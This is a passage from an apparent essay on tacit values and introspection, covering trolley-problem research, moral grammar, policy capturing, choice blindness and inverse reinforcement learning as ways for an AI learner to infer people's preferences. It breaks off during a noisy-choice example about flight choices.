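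Denise and Frank differ in at least three ways, so nobody can tell from their figures which difference people care about. Ned and Oscar both throw a switch, in stories with almost the same wording. The main difference is that Ned needs the man to be there, while Oscar would be glad if he were not. That difference moved the figure by 16 percentage points. The same gap appeared among men and women, in every age group the researchers could test, and among Catholics, Protestants and people with no religion.

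A gap of 16 points is modest, though. It would arise if one person in six drew the distinction and everyone else ignored it. The table also suggests that the intention principle does not explain most of the famous contrast between Denise and Frank. Frank and Ned both use a man as a brake, yet their figures are 45 points apart, so contact, the new threat or something else about shoving a person seems to matter more.

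Hauser and colleagues then looked at how people justified their verdicts. Of those who allowed Denise's act and condemned Frank's, 330 gave a usable explanation, and 30% of these were sufficient, even though naming any factual difference between the stories was enough. People who had read some moral philosophy did better than others (41% against 27%), but most of their explanations were also insufficient.

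Justifications for Ned and Oscar were harder to collect. When people saw both stories in one session, only 5.8% judged them differently, presumably because the stories looked so alike. So the researchers contacted people who had seen only one story and sent them the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Ned's action wrong and Oscar's permissible. The researchers excluded 45 of their justifications because they were blank or relied on added assumptions. Three of the remaining 23 were sufficient.

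Three out of 23 is a striking result, but the sample is very small. The five-month gap is also a problem, because some of the 68 may have become more lenient or stricter in that time, in which case they had no rule to state. The earlier experiment is better evidence that people struggle to state the intention principle, because people judged both stories in one sitting and left hundreds of explanations.

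### Moral judgement as grammar

John Mikhail, one of the researchers on the Ned and Oscar study, had already proposed an explanation for results like these. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) compared moral judgement to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A speaker who rejects "Which book did you meet the man who bought?" is using a rule she cannot state. Mikhail distinguished a person's *operative* principles, which produce her verdicts, from her *express* principles, which she offers to justify them. Kohlberg had studied people's express principles and assumed that they matched the operative ones.

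A linguist finds an operative rule by collecting verdicts on sentences, proposing a rule that fits them, and then building a new sentence on which that rule and its rivals disagree. The same procedure works for moral verdicts on stories about trains. Verdicts on Denise and Frank fit at least three rules, one against contact, one against creating new threats and one against using a death as a means. Ned's story separates the third rule from the first two, because a person who follows only the rule against contact, or only the rule against new threats, should judge Ned and Oscar alike. If she condemns Ned but not Oscar, only the rule about means still fits her verdicts. The researcher then has to test that rule on stories without trains, as Cushman's team did with a shark and a chemical leak, to check that it applies more widely.

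To state the rule precisely, Mikhail and his colleagues drew act trees, which are diagrams of how one act brings about another. In Ned's diagram, he throws the switch, the train turns and hits the man, and hitting the man slows the train, which lets the five escape. Without the man, the five would die. In Oscar's diagram, the train hits the man on its way to the object, but his death is on a side branch because the five would escape even if he weren't there. The rule is then that harm on the path to the goal is worse than harm on a branch. It applies to any story for which someone can draw such a diagram.

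In three experiments with 125 adults, Mikhail and colleagues found that participants largely agreed in their verdicts, and that these verdicts fitted the diagrams. The principles participants offered varied widely, and they consistently failed to state the ones they were using. Many seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions were and by how a small change of wording could reverse them.

*Elements of Moral Cognition*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Mikhail's book on the subject, gives the general argument for a moral grammar. A person can judge an unlimited number of new acts with a finite mind, so she must be using a limited set of principles. This is a good argument against a mental list of forbidden acts, but a weaker one for rules, because a person could also judge a new act by how closely it resembles acts she remembers.

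Psychologists have met this problem in experiments on artificial grammar, in which people study strings of items that obey a hidden rule. People can later respond as if they knew the rule, but they cannot describe it. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that many of these people never learned the rule. Instead, participants compared new strings with ones they remembered, or picked up small regularities such as which items tend to go together. If so, they were being asked to state a rule they had never used. A person who condemns Ned might likewise be reminded of other cases in which someone used a person as a tool. Nobody has ruled this out, but surface resemblance is a poor fit for the verdicts on Ned and Oscar, because the two stories are nearly identical on the surface.

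### Learning the rule from examples

Mikhail and his colleagues reasoned that adults cannot explicitly teach principles they are unaware of, and proposed that the principles develop from an innate faculty. But children learn a great deal that nobody explains to them. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have argued that a child could learn the difference between doing and allowing from examples, by noticing what adults do not complain about.

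Suppose a child hears adults complain ten times about something that got broken, and each time somebody had broken it. The rule could be "don't break things" or the wider "don't break things or let them get broken", since both are consistent with all ten complaints. If the wider rule were in force, and half of all breaches consisted of letting something break, the chance that all ten complaints would be about breaking is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. Under the narrower rule, every complaint would be about breaking. A child who began with no preference between the two rules should therefore end up favouring the narrower one by about a thousand to one.

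Nichols and his colleagues found that adults reason roughly like this. When people saw examples of an unfamiliar rule being broken and every example was an action, they took the rule to forbid only actions. When the examples included someone allowing something to happen, they interpreted the rule more broadly. These adults already knew the difference between doing and allowing, so the experiments cannot show how children first come to make that distinction. The account also seems to fit the action principle better than the intention principle. Parents often scold children for doing things, but they probably rarely point out that a harm was a means rather than a side effect.

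Railton (2016) also favours a learning approach to moral psychology, partly because learning theory has changed so much in the past two decades. Much that once seemed to need an innate rule now looks learnable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, the field has moved towards accounts in which culture greatly modifies a shared biological core. Whichever account is right, people can have a rule that nobody told them, and finding it means looking at their verdicts.

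### Is it a rule at all?

Cushman and his colleagues used the word "principle" for any single factor that reliably shifts people's verdicts, and said they were assuming nothing about the mental process behind it. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, warns against confusing the factor with the process, because we can know which features of an act people respond to without knowing how they get from those features to a verdict.

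Cushman and Young (2011), two members of the original team, later argued that the process is not specifically moral. They found that the differences between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, also affect people's non-moral perceptions of events, and they gave evidence that moral verdicts depend on these perceptions. For instance, a reader might see Evan as more of a cause of the man's death than Jeff, and see Ned as intending a death that Oscar only accepts. She could then apply a rule that nearly everyone can state, that it is wrong to kill people on purpose.

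If that is what happens, she has no tacit rule about means and side effects. She has an ordinary value that she could state at once, but she cannot report why one death struck her as more deliberate than another. If she told an assistant never to hurt anyone on purpose, it would have the right value but could still misjudge cases, because it would also need to know which harms she sees as being done on purpose.

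Moral judgments may also affect whether people see an act as intended. Guglielmo describes a group of theories in which people first feel that an act is bad and then see more causation and intent in it. If such a theory is right, a reader who dislikes what Ned does for some other reason would describe the death as intended because of that dislike.

*Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes a view, held by some psychologists, that emotional responses drive most moral judgement. One version holds that people recoil from up-close, personal harm, which would explain why so few allow Frank to shove the man. Hauser and colleagues replied that Ned and Oscar throw the same kind of switch at the same distance, yet some people still judge them differently. This counts against that version. A reader might still recoil from the thought of a body serving as a brake,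 but she would first have to work out that it does, which means analysing the structure of the act much as Mikhail described.

Attention could have a similar effect. To follow Ned's story, a reader has to picture the train hitting the man, but in Oscar's she can focus on the heavy object behind him. A researcher could test this by giving the man a name and a family in both stories. If readers then judged Ned and Oscar alike, the "intention principle" would describe what readers pay attention to more than what they value.

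The pattern in the verdicts is still real, and someone who only wanted to predict verdicts on new train stories could use the rule without caring what produces it. The cause matters once the stories change, because a pattern that comes from attention rather than from a value should disappear when both victims are equally vivid.

### What experts leave out

Few people have ever had to explain their verdicts on runaway trains, but even experts, who make similar decisions at work every day and in many cases teach, may not know their own rules. Kahneman and Klein (2009) explain this using the definition of intuition given by Herbert Simon, who studied expertise: the recognition of patterns stored in memory. A surgeon who recognises what to do next doesn't go through a list of steps that she could then describe.

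The educational psychologist Richard Clark and his colleagues asked surgeons to describe a procedure in their own words, then compared each description with a fuller one that the researchers had compiled from structured interviews with several specialists. The surgeons left out a good deal, including many of the points where they had to choose between two courses of action. Their trainees would have had to discover these points in the operating theatre.

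But this is a mild form of being unable to say. Specialists can answer many of the questions in a structured interview, where someone goes through the procedure with the surgeon and keeps asking what she would look for at each point and what would make her do something else. The missing steps were more like the traveller's dislike of long layovers, which one question would have brought out, than like the rule that Ned breaks. It also takes more than one surgeon to make a complete list, so a step that one of them omits may be one she does not take.

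### Policy capturing

Listing steps works for an operation, which has an order, but other experts weigh several things at once, as when a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug or an investor compares shares. Psychologists study these judgements by *policy capturing*. They collect a person's judgements on many cases, find the weighted sum that best reproduces them, and compare its weights with those the person says she uses. Management researchers also use the method, and *Policy-Capturing* (2017) recommends it for revealing the "implicit" models behind decisions at work.

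A head teacher might rate eight job applicants from 0 to 100. Each applicant's file marks them as strong or weak on subject knowledge, experience and warmth towards pupils.

| Knowledge | Experience | Warmth | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Weak | 17 |
| Strong | Weak | Weak | 38 |
| Weak | Strong | Weak | 28 |
| Strong | Strong | Weak | 37 |
| Weak | Weak | Strong | 53 |
| Strong | Weak | Strong | 62 |
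| Weak | Strong | Strong | 52 |
| Strong | Strong | Strong | 73 |

The four warm applicants average 60 and the other four average 30, so warmth is worth 30 points to her. In the same way, knowledge is worth 15 (an average of 52.5 against 37.5) and experience is worth 5 (47.5 against 42.5). Someone who is weak on everything starts from 20. If we write 1 for strong and 0 for weak, the fitted formula is

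rating = 20 + 15 × knowledge + 5 × experience + 30 × warmth.

Simple averages are enough here because each combination appears exactly once. With real files, researchers use regression, which finds the weights that minimize the squared errors.

Suppose she had divided 100 points among the three qualities before rating the applicants, giving 50 to knowledge, 30 to experience and 20 to warmth. The fitted shares are 30, 10 and 60, which would lead to a different appointment. Scaled to the same range of ratings, her stated weights would give a knowledgeable, experienced, cold applicant 60 and a warm beginner who knows little 30. The fitted formula gives them 40 and 50, and she gave them 37 and 53.

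People can misstate how much each piece of information affects their judgments. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study in which 13 stockbrokers judged shares on eight pieces of information. The correlation between the weights the brokers stated and the weights fitted to their judgments was only 0.34. People in such studies tend to overstate how much minor considerations matter to them and understate how heavily they rely on one or two.

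However, the gap between the fitted and stated weights may exaggerate how little judges know about themselves. The fitted weights draw on dozens or hundreds of judgements, while the stated weights come from one answer at the end. Some judges may also have misunderstood the question. A doctor who calls blood pressure very important may mean that it matters to the patient's health, when the researcher wanted to know how much it had affected her prescriptions.

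The choice of cases can also mislead. Researchers often invent patients in whom each measurement varies independently of the others, to make their effects easier to separate. Real patients who are overweight often have high blood pressure too, so a doctor may be used to relying on whichever she notices first. If she does the same with invented patients, the formula will give each measurement only moderate importance, and her truthful statement that both are very important will look like poor self-knowledge.

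*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) applied the method researchers use to analyse people's judgments to a formula instead. The formula used seven pieces of information to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place, but the analysis found reliable evidence of only five. By the usual standard, a person who made the same predictions in the same way and correctly listed all seven would be counted as wrong about their own judgments.

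People describe what they rely on more accurately when researchers ask more carefully. In one experiment that Newell and Shanks review, learners rated how much they had relied on each piece of information after every judgement, and their ratings agreed well with the weights fitted to their judgements. In another, researchers used structured interviews to get flight instructors to describe their policies. For 12 of the 19 instructors, the described policy predicted their judgements better than the fitted weights did.

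### When the formula beats the judge

A formula fitted to a person's judgements can also be more accurate than the person. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied clinicians who had used personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and checked both against the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas were usually a little more accurate than the clinicians. Robyn Dawes similarly found that a formula fitted to an admissions committee's judgements predicted students' later success better than the committee had.

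A formula that copies a judge can beat the judge because it leaves out the judge's mistakes. Judges make mistakes when they are tired or have just read an unusually good file. The head teacher added 11 points for experience in two of her comparisons and took one point off in the other two, while the formula adds the average, five points, every time.

Goldberg could call the clinicians' departures from their formulas mistakes because the patients had diagnoses to check against, but values offer no such check. The head gave 37 to the knowledgeable, experienced, cold applicant and 38 to the one without experience. She may have been careless. Or she may think that a cold teacher with twenty years' experience will never change, so experience counts against him but in favor of a warm colleague. That would be another example of Dancy's point, and a simple weighted sum cannot represent it. Her other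 ratings don't fit this explanation neatly, since she also gave the warm applicant who knew little no credit for experience. A learner would need to show her more applicants, or ask her about these two, before dismissing the difference as an error.

### Recognising one's own policy

People who describe their policies badly may still recognise them. In two sets of experiments, published in 1989 and 1992, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty fitted a formula to each participant's judgements and later asked participants to pick out their own formula from a collection that included other people's. According to Newell and Shanks, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) and the earlier paper both found that people did this much better than their stated weights had suggested. Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight", though the same people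 had shown only poor to moderate self-knowledge on the usual test, which compares stated with fitted weights.

Some of those participants chose among their stated policies by remembering a particular number they had written down. Harries and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, made such recall harder. In their study, 32 British family doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as ones that lower cholesterol, for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of weights fitted to doctors' decisions, one their own and 11 from colleagues, and chose the three that seemed closest to how they worked. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the charts showed the weights that doctors had *stated*, they included their own 50% of the time.

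The doctors recognised how they had behaved about as well as they recognised what they had said. But a score of 48% with three picks leaves much room for error. If some of the doctors knew their own chart and the rest guessed, about 31% knew it, because a quarter of the other 69% would have guessed correctly, bringing the total to 48%.

It is also unclear what they recognised. In a second study, Harries and colleagues recorded which information 30 doctors looked at before prescribing. This information resembled what the doctors said influenced them, but differed from the weights that fitted their decisions. The doctors may have known what they paid attention to without knowing how much it affected their decisions. Similarly, a head teacher might read every applicant's employment history closely, then appoint someone for their warmth without realising how little the history mattered.

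To state a policy, a person has to think of the right considerations and give each a numerical weight in proportion to the others. She can recognise it just by sensing that one description fits better than the others, as Polanyi's witness could pick a man out of an identity parade without being able to describe him. Recognition is therefore a useful addition to asking people what they value. A learner could infer a few possible policies from a person's past verdicts and ask her which one is hers.

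Hauser and colleagues argued that even if people could pick the right principle from a list, this would not show that they had used it. They might only be agreeing after the fact, like Pat in the example from McHugh and colleagues. Reilly and Doherty's method partly addresses this concern, because people had to pick out their own policy from those of other judges, which sounded just as reasonable. Someone who would agree with any sensible description could not do this reliably. A learner should therefore ask people to choose among plausible descriptions instead of asking whether a single description fits them.

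Even then, a person can recognise only what is on the charts. The head's eight files recorded three qualities. If she also cares whether an applicant will stay for more than a year, no weighting of those three qualities will include that. She could pick the best chart even though all of them leave out what she cares about most.

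## How accurate are the reasons people give for their choices?

A person who misdescribes her own policy usually believes what she is saying. If someone asks the head teacher why she appointed a candidate, she will answer at once and feel that she is reporting what she saw in her own mind. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether answers like hers come from introspection at all.

### Plausible causes

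Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. A person knows that she prefers one candidate, but she cannot observe how she came to prefer him. When asked why, she works out what would plausibly cause such a judgement, using ideas about causes that she shares with the people around her. For instance, when a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies were not at this one.

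In one experiment, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The researchers had included the pair "ocean-moon" to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could recall the list. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

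Some of those explanations may have been true. If 20 students in 100 name Tide after seeing the pair and 10 in 100 name it without the pair, about half of the 20 would have named it anyway, perhaps because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their subjects may often have been right that something else mattered more.

This defence is weaker for another experiment, in which researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and no difference in the knit could explain this. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

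Nisbett and Wilson also needed to explain why people are often right about themselves. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long file on a job applicant. Versions of the file differed in five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how details like these would affect someone's ratings.

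The readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the details on their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but -0.31 with the effects on their ratings of how much they liked her. The people who had never seen the file were about as accurate as the readers in both cases. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even the readers' correct reports came from common knowledge, such as the idea that good grades suggest intelligence.

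However, each woman read only one file, so the researchers could calculate the effect of the coffee only by comparing group averages. Each correlation compared five average reports with five average effects. If one reader said she disliked the applicant for her clumsiness and another said she didn't care about it, both could be right, but the averages would not show it. To find out whether a person can accurately report what influences her judgements, researchers need many judgements from that person, as in policy capturing.

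What people failed to report also matters. A shopper who does not realise that the order of the stockings affected her choice is wrong about one of its causes, but nobody values position on a table, and she may still be right that she cares about the knit. The ratings of the applicant are more worrying for someone who wants to learn values, because how much a reader likes a clumsy stranger depends partly on what she cares about in people.

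### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when people give false reasons for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

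Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% when it includes everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*.

Some of the explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had. A participant who had picked a blonde woman might say that he made his choice because of the woman's dark hair. Other explanations described the original choice, for example by praising the woman's smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found that people explained swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones, so a listener can't rely on how a reason sounds to judge whether it is true. The experiment doesn't show how often people's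 reasons for their real choices are false, because the researchers had no independent record of why people made those choices.

People may not care much which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing reversed versions underneath. For example, someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to.

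The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed. Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed opinions on current issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. In all, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued at least once for the opposite of their own answer so clearly that three raters who did not know the original answer all agreed on which side the participant was arguing for. Participants with stronger opinions noticed more reversals, but even when they had originally answered 1 or 9, they missed 31% of them.

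This seems to conflict with the interviews about Julie and Mark, in which students gave up their reasons but kept their verdicts. However, those students were resisting another person's arguments, while the people in the park were looking at what appeared to be their own answers. The topics also differed, since most people have condemned incest all their lives but few have had to decide how much surveillance a state may carry out.

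Hall and colleagues note that their result is also a problem for Haidt. If moral verdicts come from gut feelings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. But I would not expect people to have strong feelings about every question in the survey. A woman who cares about both privacy and safety can sincerely argue for whichever side of the surveillance debate her form seems to require. In her case, the reversal is evidence that a rating from 1 to 9 is a poor measure of how she balances the two values, but not that she lacks either.

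### A week later

Whether a reversal matters depends partly on how long it lasts. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people at Lund University to mark their agreement with political proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The survey software then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint. Participants accepted 52% of these changes. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

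When people had accepted a false answer, 73% of their new ratings minutes later were on the same side of the midpoint as the false answer, and 41% were a week later. When answers had not been altered, only 11% and 12% of ratings crossed the midpoint at those times.

The 41% overstates how easily the software could change an opinion. People tended to correct the answers they were most confident about, so the changes they accepted were mostly to weaker opinions. On average, ratings for all altered answers, including those people corrected, shifted about 13 points more than ratings for unaltered answers after a few minutes, and about five points more after a week.

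Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the others also had to give reasons. Among people who accepted a false answer, giving reasons moved the next rating roughly ten points further towards it. So a made-up explanation can help create the opinion it is supposed to explain. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. They note that Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a similar shift in preferences for faces, which had disappeared a week later.

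An AI assistant could have this effect by accident. If it wrongly records that a user prefers morning meetings and asks her why, she may come up with a reason and then start to prefer them.

### Noticing without saying so

In these experiments, the researchers relied mainly on participants to say when they noticed a swap, but a person can notice one without mentioning it. Psychologists in Tübingen looked for this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and asked which picture in each pair was more beautiful. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer then displayed the picture the participant had rejected, and the participant had to explain the choice.

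Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers later revealed the trick and asked which trials it had affected. Participants identified 84% of the swaps, with few false alarms, including 83% of those they had not reported. Their pupils had widened at the unreported swaps too, compared with trials in which they saw the picture they had chosen.

Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the trials. All ten later said they had noticed, and nine had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had gone along with it and given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. These people knew what they had chosen and gave the answers they thought the task required, so they were not confabulating.

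The results for faces were less clear. In a second experiment, 23 people saw black-and-white faces. They reported 60% of the swaps at the time but identified only 43% afterwards, including 29% of the ones they had not reported. The memory test may have been too hard, since they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had reported. Still, some of them may have missed the change. Politeness can explain much of the silence about the colour photographs, but nobody has shown that it explains the results with faces or moral opinions. Hall and colleagues gave people several chances to admit to suspicions afterwards, and they still did not report most of the reversals.

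Participants were also more likely to point out that they had received the wrong item when the experimenter seemed less reliable. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that gave participants hints about how competent the experimenter was. People presumably find it easier to say "that's not what I chose" to someone who looks likely to have mixed up the cards.

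### When looking for reasons changes the judgement

Asking people for reasons can change what they think, even when nobody tricks them. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that expert tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked far apart. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for the other students.

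Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that some qualities are easier to put into words than others. A student who has to give a reason may write that a jam is lumpy, even if the lumps hardly affected how much she enjoyed it. Once she has written this, she treats the lumpiness as important and changes her rating to match.

Expert opinion is an odd standard for judging a person's taste in jam, since a student could know exactly what she likes and disagree with every expert. In a later experiment, Wilson and other colleagues avoided this problem by letting students choose a poster to take home and using their own later opinions as the standard. Some weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with their posters than those who had not. This supports the idea that searching for reasons had led them away from what they liked, although the experiment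 was not a repeat of the jam study.

The danger is greatest for tacit values, because a person's list of reasons will leave out what she can't put into words. Someone choosing between flats may write down the rent and the commute but overlook the feeling of calm that made her want to stay in one flat. So it is safer to ask people for their judgment before asking for their reasons.

### The case for introspection

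Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems, thought that Nisbett and Wilson had asked the wrong kind of question. On their account, a person can accurately report what she is attending to, because it is in her short-term memory. If she thinks aloud while working on a puzzle, her words will follow her steps, and talking will slow her down but change little else. She can also recall many of the steps just after a short task. But if someone asks her why she took a step, or how she usually solves such puzzles, she may have to supply an answer that was never in her memory.

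A shopper who thought aloud at the stocking table might have said "this one feels nice, this one's about the same, this one too, I'll take this". That would accurately record her thoughts, and a researcher who heard it could have guessed why shoppers chose the last pair so often. However, Ericsson and Simon's argument does not support most everyday explanations, because people rarely think aloud, and others usually want to know why they made a choice.

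Newell and Shanks raised a related objection in their 2014 review. They argued that a fair test of self-knowledge has to ask people about what actually drove their choice, soon after they make it, and in a way that makes it easy for them to say what they know. They thought the stocking experiment asked about the wrong thing. The shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and, finding each pair as good as the one before, settled on a late one. If so, each shopper chose by comparing quality, and position mattered only because it set the order of her comparisons. She was then right to deny that she had preferred a pair because it was on the right.

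This is a good answer to the claim that the shoppers knew nothing about how they had chosen, but any who said the pair they chose had a finer knit were still wrong.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test so far in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine features. In two studies, the options were homes to rent, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards, participants said how much they had cared about each feature, and the researchers compared these answers with the feature weights that best fitted the participants' choices.

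Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of participants added up all the features, each with its own weight, as older studies had assumed everyone does. Others went by a single feature, counted every feature they cared about equally, or noted which option was better on each feature and ignored by how much. Some combined these shortcuts. Assuming the wrong method can make an honest report look mistaken, so the researchers estimated each person's method before fitting the weights.

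For homes, the average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. For films it was 0.57, well above the stockbrokers' 0.34. Many people choosing homes used just one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

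Morris and colleagues then ran Nisbett and Wilson's test, comparing people with outside observers. Each observer saw all 100 of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing accurately how that participant had chosen. The observers' average correlation was still lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants evidently knew something about their choices that the observers couldn't work out by watching. They might have remembered what they were thinking, or relied on general knowledge of themselves, such as "I'd hate a small home". Morris and colleagues doubt that general self-knowledge explains the whole difference, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

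The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

The experiment made accurate reports easier by listing every feature by name in a table and telling participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. People viewing a real flat have no such list to point out features like a damp smell in the hall. But Nisbett and Wilson had made accurate reports harder by picking influences they expected people to miss. The two sets of results are compatible if people can report how much weight they gave to the things they were considering, but often fail to notice other influences, such as the order in which they saw the options.

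### When a report is likely to be accurate

The best time to ask people why they made a choice is soon afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, because people forget what was in front of them and instead cite whatever usually causes such a choice. Morris and colleagues asked their participants straight after the last choice. The study did not test whether people can predict their future choices, which they have to do when they write instructions for an AI agent.

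Reports are also more reliable when the considerations are concrete and have names. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people overlook the effects of tone of voice and posture because they have few words for them. They thought people would also overlook the effects of things that did not happen. For example, a woman might not realize that she thinks a colleague dislikes her because he never says hello. A question about "size" or "traffic" avoids these problems, but only for the considerations it names.

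The person should feel free to say "I don't know" or "that isn't what I chose". Offering a way to correct mistakes isn't enough, since people in Strandberg's survey accepted half of the false answers even though every answer had a "change" button beside it. An assistant could ask for someone's view again before showing her its record of her preference, and describe that record as a guess. It should also ask which considerations mattered and how much, instead of asking her to defend the choice.

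These conditions make people more likely to be right about their reasons, but any particular person may still be wrong. In the studies of homes and films, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues found that reasoning ability, attention and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict it. People who think they know themselves well may not, so a learner has to compare what each person says with some of the choices that person makes.

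## What can be learned from choices alone?

A learner could ignore people's explanations and look only at their choices. It would still have to assume something about how people's values lead to their choices, and a wrong assumption can make it infer the wrong values.

### From purchases to goals

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behavior that relied only on what people bought and what else they could have bought with the same money. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the satisfaction they brought, which nobody could observe.

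Suppose apples cost €1 each and pears €2, and a woman with €10 buys four apples and three pears. She could have bought eight apples and one pear, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more pears. Later the prices swap and she has €17, enough for either basket. If she now buys eight apples and one pear, no fixed ranking explains both purchases unless she likes the baskets equally. As long as her purchases stay consistent, an economist can use them to rank baskets and predict what she will buy at new prices, but the ranking does not explain why she likes pears.

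Inferring a person's values from her purchases assumes that she buys what she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept this as a reasonable approximation in many cases. But they point out that a person who misses a goal she could have reached did not necessarily want to miss it.

An observer can identify some goals only from a series of actions. A driver who stays behind a slow lorry may enjoy driving slowly, or she may be about to leave the motorway. Inverse reinforcement learning extends Samuelson's idea to such cases. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a computer searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total over time. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000)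 addresses the opposite problem, where the learner has the behaviour and must find the reward function.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng use driving as an example of a task where people find it hard to write down how they trade one aim off against another. Their method assumes that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include speed and distance from other cars. As in policy capturing, the weights represent how much each feature matters, but the benefit of a lane change may come only a minute later, so the learner has to fit the weights to the whole drive. Learning the driver's goals is worth this effort because they still apply in new situations. If a road is closed, for example, a machine that has learned her goals can plan a detour, which it could not do by copying her movements alone.

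Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because it makes no action worse than another. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This gives the learner an answer, but the actual values of the person being observed may favour that behaviour by a narrower margin.

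According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, even perfect knowledge of a person's best behaviour is not enough to determine what that person values. They offer a solution for people who act with some randomness. If someone takes the better of two options nine times in ten, the learner can estimate how much better it is. If she always took it, the learner could tell only which one was better.

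### People who usually pick what they prefer

The standard way to allow for randomness is the *noisy-choice model*, in which people usually, but not always, pick the option they value more. For two options, A and B, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A) = exp(βU(A)) / (exp(βU(A)) + exp(βU(B))).

The *utilities* U(A) and U(B) measure how much the person values each option. The expression exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. β sets how reliably she picks the option she values more. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost never picks the option she values less. Only the difference between the utilities matters, and if they are equal, P(A) is one half whatever β is.

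Suppose a traveller has to choose between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. If the traveller cares mainly about money, the cheap flight has a utility of 2 and the fast flight has a utility of 1. If she cares mainly about time, the utilities are reversed. The learner starts by treating these two possibilities as equally likely and sets β to 2.

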